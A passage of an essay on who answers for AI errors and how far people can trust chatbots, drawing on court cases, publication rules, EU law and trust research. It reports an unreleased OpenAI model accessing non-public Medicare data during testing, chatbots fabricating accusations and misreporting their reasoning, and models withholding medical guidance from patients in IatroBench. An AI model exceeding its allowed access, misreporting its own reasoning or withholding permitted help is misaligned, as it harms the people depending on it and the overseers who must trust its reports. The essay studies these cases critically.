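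Retraining or withdrawing a model affects every instance, including those that gave good answers. It would be unjust to suspend every pharmacist who attended the same college because one of them made a mistake. Penalizing every instance is easier to justify, because they share the weights that made the error likely and, if they have no interests, the penalty wrongs none of them. But sometimes the cause lies outside the weights, as when an instance repeats a false entry from a database, and retraining the model might not remove it.

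Some purposes of sanctioning people carry over to models better than others. A hospital can protect patients by refusing to let a model answer questions about medicines, much as a regulator protects them by removing a pharmacist from the register. A developer can make a model less likely to repeat an error. Neither measure requires the model to suffer. Fleig-Goldstein similarly would justify severe sanctions as a way to exclude incompetent agents, not as deserved punishment. But deterrence works only on someone who cares about the penalty, so if models have no interests, it has to be aimed at the people and companies behind them.

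### Taking responsibility by choice

Perhaps people can close part of the responsibility gap by volunteering to take the blame. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. But blame implies fault, and a commander who took every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong, even if she agreed to be blamed.

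Answerability is easier to take on voluntarily, because it consists largely of duties, and people take on duties whenever they make promises. Someone can promise to explain what happened, apologise, check on the injured person, and try to prevent a repeat. This can matter to the injured person even if nobody was at fault. Without it, they may feel that others have treated the harm as bad luck or an insurance claim. Answerability also gives them some control, since they can insist on an explanation or decide they don't need one.

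Only someone who was involved in building a chatbot or putting it to use can answer for its advice. A stranger who offered to do so couldn't explain the advice, and the offer might seem insulting. A clinic that places a chatbot on its website could tell patients beforehand that it will answer for the advice, which would also make the clinic the kind of voucher that Sparrow and Flenady have in mind. The clinic could also take on these duties after a patient had been harmed.

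If answering for a chatbot is voluntary, some people will refuse, leaving some patients with nobody to turn to. An institution could instead make it a condition of certain jobs, so that whoever decides to use a chatbot for medical advice must also answer for what it tells patients. This is fairer than making that person accept blame in advance, because she can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. A chatbot can easily write that it takes full responsibility, but the clinic is better placed to call the patient the following week and make sure the next patient is warned.

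## Who answers when an AI system gets something wrong?

A clinic may volunteer to answer for its chatbot, but courts, journals and regulators have to decide who answers for an error even when no one volunteers. They have mostly done so without asking whether the system believed anything.

### An airline's refund policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, a representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still didn't get his refund, so he went to British Columbia's Civil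 Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quotes the passage, which shows that this was Rivers's description of where the argument led, though commentators often report it as the airline's own argument. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

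Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently told him something untrue or misleading through the chatbot, and that he relied on this and lost money. The airline was negligent because it failed to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so the chatbot's own beliefs, if it had any, didn't matter. The chatbot probably wasn't even a large language model, since ChatGPT came out that same month.

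Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports damages of $650.88. Outsiders couldn't check whether the airline kept its promise to update the chatbot, but the published decision recorded the error under the airline's name. The case suits the view that a chatbot speaks for its company, because an airline has a refund policy for a chatbot to state.

### An invented accusation

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was covering. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which broadly means harming someone's reputation by telling another person something false about them.

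Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she emphasised four circumstances: ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the document, OpenAI's terms of use said that outputs might be inaccurate, the journalist had his own copy of the complaint, and he quickly realised that the summary was made up. He never published the accusation.

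The ruling is reasonable on these facts, but the terms of use seem the weakest of the four. A general warning applies equally to true and false answers, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. If such a warning were always enough, a company could show an accusation to millions of people with a caution underneath. Air Canada lost after making a related argument, that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

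Cason also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Leading the industry is a low standard if the whole industry is careless, but negligence can at least be judged for a chatbot, because it concerns the care that people took over the system as a whole. American defamation law often raises a further question that is much harder to apply.

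### Whose state of mind?

A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove spite. Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must eventually prove actual malice by the particular people responsible for the publication.

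At a newspaper, the people whose knowledge matters are easy to identify, because a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor read it. When a chatbot produces an accusation, nobody at the company has seen it before the user does. Even if a reliable probe of the network showed that it had represented the accusation as false, the plaintiff would still need to show what somebody at the company knew.

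People at the company do know that their model sometimes makes things up. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about named people a day and invents an accusation in one of every 10,000 answers. Its makers can be almost certain that it will produce about 100 false accusations tomorrow, but they can't predict which answers will contain them. Walters argued that OpenAI's general knowledge of its model's errors was enough for actual malice. He lost because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

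A person can try to give a company that knowledge by complaining. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, publicly told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. According to his legal complaint, Google's AI products then made 22 more false statements about him by mid-October, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

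In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. She reasoned that his letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people might have done nothing. At this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is conceivable, so she did not find that any of this happened. If the case continues, it may matter how specific the warnings were, because someone told that a model invents one accusation about a man has good reason to expect others but doesn't yet know what they will be.

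Starbuck also relies on the AI's own confessions. He alleges that it admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was accusing the AI of constant fabrication while asking the court to believe its admissions. Adams answered that the AI might conceivably track its users, understand its own design and have reported both correctly. She called the theory about its design sensational, but left it for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

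Discovery is unlikely to support the confessions. Chatbots apologise to almost anyone with a grievance, and experiments have found that models often misreport what influenced their answers. The exact number of users doesn't show that anything was counting them. Google's logs and employees' emails would be far better evidence of who saw the statements and who knew about them.

Other disputes may end without a ruling. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta settled a similar suit by Starbuck in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. A settlement can satisfy the person who complained, but it gives the public no finding about what went wrong. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine AI defamation claims filed in American courts by June 2026.

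### Google's own words

In Germany, someone whose reputation suffers from an unlawful statement can ask a court to forbid it without proving fault. The claimant still has to show that the defendant is responsible for the statement, so it matters more who is speaking.

In January 2026 Google's autocomplete was suggesting the German word for "scam" after the name of a Munich publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, which described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links.

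LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected these arguments in May and issued a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains why the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement. The overview evaluated the search results in new words, advised readers, for example, not to pay unjustified demands, and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. To an ordinary user, it looked like Google's answer to the question.

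Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same feature. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews mentioned its brands while directing shoppers to cheaper imitations. The court held that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, partly because each statement in the overview linked to a matching search result. The decisions don't conflict, because trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests. Together they suggest that a company is more likely to be held responsible for generated text the further the text departs from its sources, which would make hallucinations the hardest outputs to disown.

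A similar argument could matter in the United States, where a law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose program creates an accusation nobody else had made.

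The Munich publishers had trouble getting a correction. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same accusations. A later version of the overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. This correction was good in that it appeared in the same place as the error, but people who had read the first version had no reason to search again.

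Google argued that the change removed any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, because nobody could rule out that the system would generate something similar again. A newspaper that withdraws an article can be fairly sure that it won't reappear.

### Why a chatbot can't be an author

Journals faced a version of this question in early 2023, when several scientific papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both ruled that year that AI tools can't be authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. The medical editors define an author as someone who contributes substantially to the research, helps write or revise the paper, approves the final version, and agrees to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that somebody investigates any doubts about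 its accuracy.

A chatbot may write much of a paper, but it can't declare who funded the research or open an investigation if a reader questions the data years later. The editors therefore separate contributing to science from being responsible for errors, which Miller's argument connects. A model can contribute to a paper, but the people who submit the paper are responsible for all of it, including what the model wrote.

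Journals also have an established way to correct errors in public. In February 2024 a Frontiers journal retracted a biology article days after publishing it, after readers noticed that its AI-generated pictures showed a rat with impossible anatomy and nonsensical labels. The retraction notice stays with the article, so later readers can see what happened and who the authors were. The authorship rule had made clear who was responsible, but it hadn't ensured that anyone checked the pictures carefully enough. The journal published the article even though a reviewer had questioned the pictures.

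### Inaccurate data and defective products

People who aren't authors or public figures may have another remedy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand that false information about them be corrected. They don't have to prove malice or that a reader believed the falsehood. The Munich judges pointed out that companies can't use this right, which is why the publishers had to rely on other law.

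The privacy group noyb has used it in complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. The second, in 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered with a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details such as his home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

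That objection shows how poorly a right to correction fits a language model. A clerk can find and replace a wrong date of birth in a database, but a network has no such entry, and it may produce the wrong date in some conversations and the right one in others. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model trained on personal data counts as containing it depends on the case. A company can add a search tool or a filter so that users stop seeing a falsehood, without changing the weights. That may be enough for Holmen's neighbours, but it is less reassuring if other companies build products on the same weights without the filter.

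Someone injured by an AI system's answer can bring a different kind of claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link where it is likely. Manufacturers also can't avoid liability just because a product learned the harmful behaviour after the sale, the excuse that creates the responsibility gap in the lift example.

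The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, or the executive's missed meeting. It also doesn't cover damage to reputation, violations of privacy, or discrimination, so it wouldn't have helped Walters, Starbuck or Holmen. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

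The customer who went to hospital after taking verapamil with Paxlovid has the kind of injury the directive covers, but might still lose because the directive's preamble says that information isn't a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old law in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its false answer was also just information. The customer could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the company's software produced the false answer, and that the defect was in the software. The customer's argument seems better, but courts haven't yet ruled on it.

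### A company apologises for its agents

Institutions have to deal with what AI systems do as well as what they say. On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, the model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

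Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions about the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, beginning with an apology. He called the breach accidental but didn't use that to excuse the company from answering for it. He said OpenAI had delayed telling the people affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have told them much sooner. A patient can demand this kind of account from a pharmacist under the duty of candour. A chatbot couldn't have given Kwon's account, because most of it concerned decisions that people made after the model had finished.

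Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon said this had enabled OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. A faster warning is better evidence of a correction than an apology, but the second hack suggests that the company had improved its reporting more than its control of the agents.

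The committee depended heavily on OpenAI for its facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed. OpenAI was using its own AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. This would give companies less discretion about when to disclose an incident, but someone would still have to find it first. A parliamentary committee can question a company in public and recommend new laws, but it can't compensate anyone. By the time of the hearing, the government hadn't decided whether the breach had violated existing law.

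### The errors that nobody reports

Each of these processes began when someone noticed that something had gone wrong and thought it worth pursuing. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of what the chatbot told him and was willing to bring a case over $650.88. Someone who lost $40 would probably have given up, even if the chatbot had cost thousands of other people the same amount.

Errors in private conversations are even harder to detect, because the person harmed may never see the answer or connect it to the harm. Starbuck says two people approached him in 2025 about what Google's AI had told them. Someone who read an accusation, believed it and decided not to hire him would have had no reason to contact him. The customer who takes verapamil may feel dizzy, blame COVID-19, and recover without suspecting the chatbot's answer.

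Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer, one in 20 of them notices, and one in ten of those complains. The company hears from 50 people, or 0.5% of those it misinformed. Their complaints are also unrepresentative, because people notice wrong answers that contradict what they know or cost them money, and tend to miss those that agree with what they already thought. If a sycophantic chatbot confirms a customer's mistaken guess that two drugs are safe together, the customer is especially unlikely to report the error.

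A company that wants to know about such errors has to look for them, as OpenAI eventually did with its agents' records. The company could check a random sample of real answers against a reliable source, but this means reading what people have told a chatbot about their health. Testing the model on questions the company writes itself would protect customers' privacy, but it would find errors only on the drug pairs that someone there thought to ask about.

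## Can people trust a speaker that may have no beliefs?

People report few of a chatbot's errors to its company, so users mostly have to judge for themselves how far to rely on it. The sceptic assumes that it makes sense to trust a speaker, or to stop trusting it, only if it has beliefs, is accountable and can make lasting corrections. Whether that is true depends on what trust is and on how well people can judge a source that talks like a person.

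### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were only relying on his habits. In Baier's sense, you trust someone when you count on their good will and so leave them able to harm you.

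A customer who trusts the pharmacist counts on her to care whether they come to harm, including from things they didn't know to ask about. If they ask only whether to take Paxlovid with food, they expect her to notice the verapamil on their record and warn them. If she noticed it and didn't bother to mention it, they could reasonably feel betrayed.

People rely on thermometers even though thermometers have no beliefs. If one reads 22°C in a room where water is freezing, its owner stops using it. The owner only needs a way to check the readings. This is a good objection to the sceptic, because it shows that people can sensibly start or stop relying on an instrument without asking what it believes. The same applies to a clinic that relies on a chatbot it has tested.

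The objection doesn't show that people can trust a chatbot in Baier's sense. It makes sense to count on a chatbot's good will only if it has some, and it is hard to see how something without beliefs or goals could have any. But customers can trust the people at the clinic who chose the chatbot, and would have good reason to feel betrayed if they learned that nobody there had tested it.

The thermometer is also an unusually easy case because it shows only a number. A chatbot answers in a confident or hesitant tone, often adds an explanation, and replies when a user complains. These cues help people decide whether to believe each other, but they can mislead when they come from a chatbot, so checking its answers may be harder than the comparison with a thermometer suggests.

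### Judging a chatbot by a few answers

Most people test a chatbot by using it. Suppose 10% of its answers about medicines are false. If the errors are independent, the chance that a customer's first ten questions all get true answers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The customer would have to ask 29 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one false answer, and would then have to recognise it as false.

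People also use one answer to predict whether the next will be right. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people a question that a person or a model had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 types of task. The judgements followed consistent patterns, but models often didn't perform as people predicted. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

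When a model improves, a larger share of the answers people rely on can be false, because people trust it with harder questions. In an invented example, people see that a weak model is poor at pharmacology and give it only 10 easy questions, of which it gets 9 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it the same 10 questions and 90 harder ones, and it gets 80 of the 100 right. The stronger model is better at pharmacology, but 20% of the answers people rely on from it are false, compared with 10% from the weak model.

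Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the uneven performance behind it remains. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points to recent work on the "jagged frontier" of AI, where a model does impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a closely related one. We expect a pharmacist who can explain how Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil to know which of two tablets is stronger. The same explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it will correctly identify the stronger tablet.

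### Does fluent text replace judgement?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem goes beyond bad predictions. They trace epistemia, the feeling of knowing something without having judged it, partly to the way chatbots present information. A chatbot gives users one finished answer, so they can skip comparing documents as they would with a search engine. They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. In their view, it makes sense to call trust excessive only if the system could deserve some trust, and a language model couldn't.

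Much of the evidence about readers comes from research on how people judge one another. People tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to process, even when an experimenter has artificially made it easier. Jurors in a mock trial rated confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one who described the same accident. They learned to discount confidence that didn't match accuracy only through experience.

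These findings make it likely that people give chatbots undeserved credit for good prose. But the jurors were still judging, using cues that often work, so the findings don't show that people stop judging. The eyewitness experiment suggests that people can learn if they find out when the witness was wrong. A customer who never discovers that the answer about verapamil was false can't learn from the mistake.

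In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested something closer to the claim about chatbots. They had models, including GPT-4o, answer multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People then read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their answers. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate.

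That supports part of the claim, since length swayed readers even though it was no guide to accuracy. But another result from the study counts against the claim. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' confidence, for example adding that the model wasn't sure, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers who had given up evaluating would have ignored the change. It seems more likely that people were weighing the evidence they had, and that the original wording was poor evidence.

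People do sometimes fail to check. Erdal mentions a report that cited eleven sources that didn't exist. It was meant to provide the factual basis for closing eight schools in the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø, and its writers later admitted relying on ChatGPT. Such cases don't show how often people fail to check, or whether they failed because the prose was fluent or because they had a deadline. A better test would give two groups the same answers and the same means of checking them, make the text more fluent for one group, and count how often each group checked.

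Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that even an accurate answer does harm if the user skips the work of judgement. But a customer who takes the pharmacist's word skips that work too. The pharmacist may have done it for them, which is an important difference between the sources, but the customer's state of mind could be the same in both cases. Karnatak and colleagues offer a more useful distinction. Deference to an answer is informed if reliable signals justify it, uninformed if the user accepts the answer simply because that is easiest, and misinformed if the user pays attention to misleading signals. Only informed deference is a good basis for relying on a chatbot, and the concept of epistemia doesn't separate it from the other two kinds.

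### What a hedge is worth

Whether deference is informed depends partly on whether a chatbot sounds unsure in the right places. Suppose it gives 100 answers about medicines, 10 of them false, and hedges 20 of the 100 with a phrase such as "I'm not certain". The hedges may or may not track the errors:

| | False among the 20 hedged answers | False among the 80 plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging tracks error | 8 (40%) | 2 (2.5%) |
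| Hedging doesn't track error | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The chatbot is right 90% of the time in both cases, so a test that counts only right answers would give them the same score. But suppose a pharmacist has time to check 20 answers. If she picks the hedged ones, she catches 8 of the 10 errors in the first case. In the second case she catches 2, the number she could expect from checking 20 answers at random.

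Users also have to understand what a hedge or a refusal means. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. More than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries have used it. At first the collection held about 50 reports and the system declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, so users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, the system declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. The early users' conclusion was reasonable, because even if a system's refusals are honest, it isn't much use to people when it can't answer half of their questions.

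A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In IatroBench, a set of medical test cases that Karnatak and colleagues discuss, researchers put the same 22 clinical problems to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The models gave the doctor more complete guidance. For example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was only advised to see a professional. Someone who gets that reply can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it. Automated testing may miss the problem too. A language model used as a judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful.

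### Complaining to an instrument that answers back

Asking a chatbot whether its earlier answer was right doesn't provide an independent check, because the same system produces both answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and it answered that they were, although it had made them up. In 2023 the court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm for submitting the cases and continuing to defend them after others had raised doubts.

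People readily find meaning in replies, even when there is none. Erdal describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told people they were trying a new form of psychotherapy. The participants asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and, without knowing it, received random answers. They treated the answers as considered advice and often explained what the therapist had meant.

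ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned its users' words into stock questions, and anyone who pressed it to explain itself would probably soon find that it couldn't. But a language model can produce a suitable explanation for almost any complaint. Erdal argues that this performative accountability can make a chatbot seem more competent than it is.

One of Erdal's users had received several web links that didn't work and asked whether ChatGPT had made up the websites. It answered, in a cheerful tone, that it had. The user replied with an insult and left, apparently believing that the chatbot had deceived them. Before that answer, the obvious explanation was that ChatGPT couldn't produce working links. Another user asked whether it had hallucinated an asteroid's number. It answered that it hadn't and called the problem an error in the information it had provided. A third user, who had noticed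 a false detail about a court case, didn't complain and just asked for the paragraph again without it. ChatGPT produced the new paragraph without apologizing.

The user's approach seems to have shaped these replies more than the errors did. Erdal analysed only six conversations in detail, all with versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is. The user who asked about hallucination thought it worth asking the chatbot for an explanation but rejected the one it gave, which suggests that users aren't simply fooled. Erdal calls such a chatbot a "socioinstrument", a tool that people know is faulty but still expect to explain itself.

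### Grok's apology

Journalists made a similar mistake in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok then posted an apology for an image of two young girls that it had generated on 28 December. The apology expressed deep regret and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter.

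The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* put the apology in its headline. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) relied on another Grok post, which claimed "we" had found the lapses and were urgently fixing them. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called that post an admission.

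Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) explains that Grok wrote the apology because a user had told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When somebody asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that too, dismissing the image as just pixels. The Hill's story did mention that a user had requested the apology, and Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) made clear that xAI hadn't posted it.

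Grok produced both an apology and a refusal to apologise on request, so neither was evidence of regret or of what anyone at xAI was doing. Techdirt concludes that no language model can ever apologise or confess, but this case doesn't establish anything so general.

The company itself acted quite differently. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that on 3 January X's safety team blamed the users who had requested the images and did not apologize for how Grok worked. Three days later, WIRED's reporters counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had published in under five minutes.

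The company limited Grok's image tools that week. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok's claim that a fix was under way had appeared 12 days earlier. Somebody at xAI may have been working on one by then, but readers couldn't learn that from Grok. The headlines made it seem that someone had accepted responsibility when nobody had. Reuters later corrected its error publicly by changing its headline and adding more reporting.

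### Do apologies restore trust?

An apology might still affect how people feel about a machine, whether or not the machine means it. Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies didn't always help. The number of mistakes matters too. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (World Economic Forum, 2023) covers a study in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise could fully repair people's trust after they saw a robot make three mistakes.

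*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews this research before proposing a system for handling household robots' failures. It also reports that a robot can regain more trust by accepting blame than by denying it, and that a robot that promises to do better and then fails loses more trust than one that tried a simpler way to repair trust.

*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, finds mixed evidence on whether explanations help, and cites a study in which a commitment to reform restored more trust than an explanation did. If that holds for chatbots, a promise to improve would restore more trust than an explanation, but a chatbot can't keep that promise unless its company changes something. The chatbot that gave wrong laptop links, for example, promised to do its best with future requests, but it had no way to make its next conversation any better.

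In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made an error and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one described how the error happened.

People generally preferred apologies that included an explanation, but not for every error. They preferred empathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. They had no clear preference when it had invented a journal article. Every option included an apology and the correction always worked, so the experiment shows which apologies people like but doesn't test whether apologising restores trust.

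The preference for explanations is risky because apologies that include them may be the most likely to contain a second error. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the explanations in their study, including one that attributed the error to stereotypes in the training data. A real chatbot has to generate its own, and experiments by Freedman and Toni and by Zhou and colleagues found that models often misreport what influenced their answers.

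Restoring trust isn't always desirable. If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong both before and after it apologises, a customer who trusts it as much as before has learned nothing from the error. A good apology would restore trust only as far as the chance of another error had fallen. Researchers who measure only whether trust recovers can't distinguish such an apology from one that is just charming.

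### Designs that make errors visible

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) tries to make a chatbot's expressions of doubt and admissions of error mean something. Its method adds a layer of ordinary software around a language model without changing the model's weights. For each claim, the layer records a confidence between 0 and 1 and the claim's source, which can be the model's weights, a retrieved document, an inference, or the user.

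The layer estimates confidence in two ways. It averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and it has the model answer the question eight more times to see how often the answers agree. It uses the lower figure, and a fixed table sets the wording to match. The layer states a claim from the model's weights plainly if the confidence is at least 0.75, hedges if it is between 0.40 and 0.75, and declines to answer if it is below 0.40. It never states a claim plainly if the model inferred it or the user supplied it.

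The layer writes "I was wrong" only if its log shows that it has replaced one stored claim with another. A user's anger alone therefore can't produce an apology, but a false correction sometimes can. The layer accepts a correction if its confidence in the stored claim is below 0.75, or if a document in its collection supports the correction. If it held "verapamil and Paxlovid are safe together" with 0.9 confidence, it would reject a customer's correct objection unless the collection contained the warning. If it held the opposite, true claim with 0.7 confidence, it would accept a customer's false correction even if the documents supported the original claim. Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any weakly held claim in this way.

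Cochinescu tested the layer on 60 facts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Every admission of error matched a logged change, as the design guarantees. When the layer already held a claim, it accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. But the hedging failed its planned test. Hedging can be scored by the chance that a true answer gets more confident wording than a false one, counting ties as half. In the example of 100 answers, the score is 0.83 when hedging tracks error and 0.50 when it doesn't. When the layer used only token probabilities, it scored 0.41, so it tended to word false answers slightly more confidently than true ones. When it used only agreement between repeated answers, it scored 0.66.

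Cochinescu discovered this difference after the planned test had failed. A follow-up test of the better setting met its targets when the analysis treated conversations as the independent units, but was inconclusive when it treated the 60 facts that way. No people took part, so nobody yet knows whether the layer would help users judge answers. The study does show that hedging needs testing as much as the answers do, since a confidence figure that sounds reasonable can be misleading.

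Karnatak and colleagues ask what conditions must hold for a particular person to have adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer. They avoid assuming that the system believes anything. They adopt the idea, from Baier and other philosophers, that a trustworthy speaker is both competent and responsive to the people who depend on her. Responsiveness stands in for good will, and researchers can look for it in a system's behaviour.

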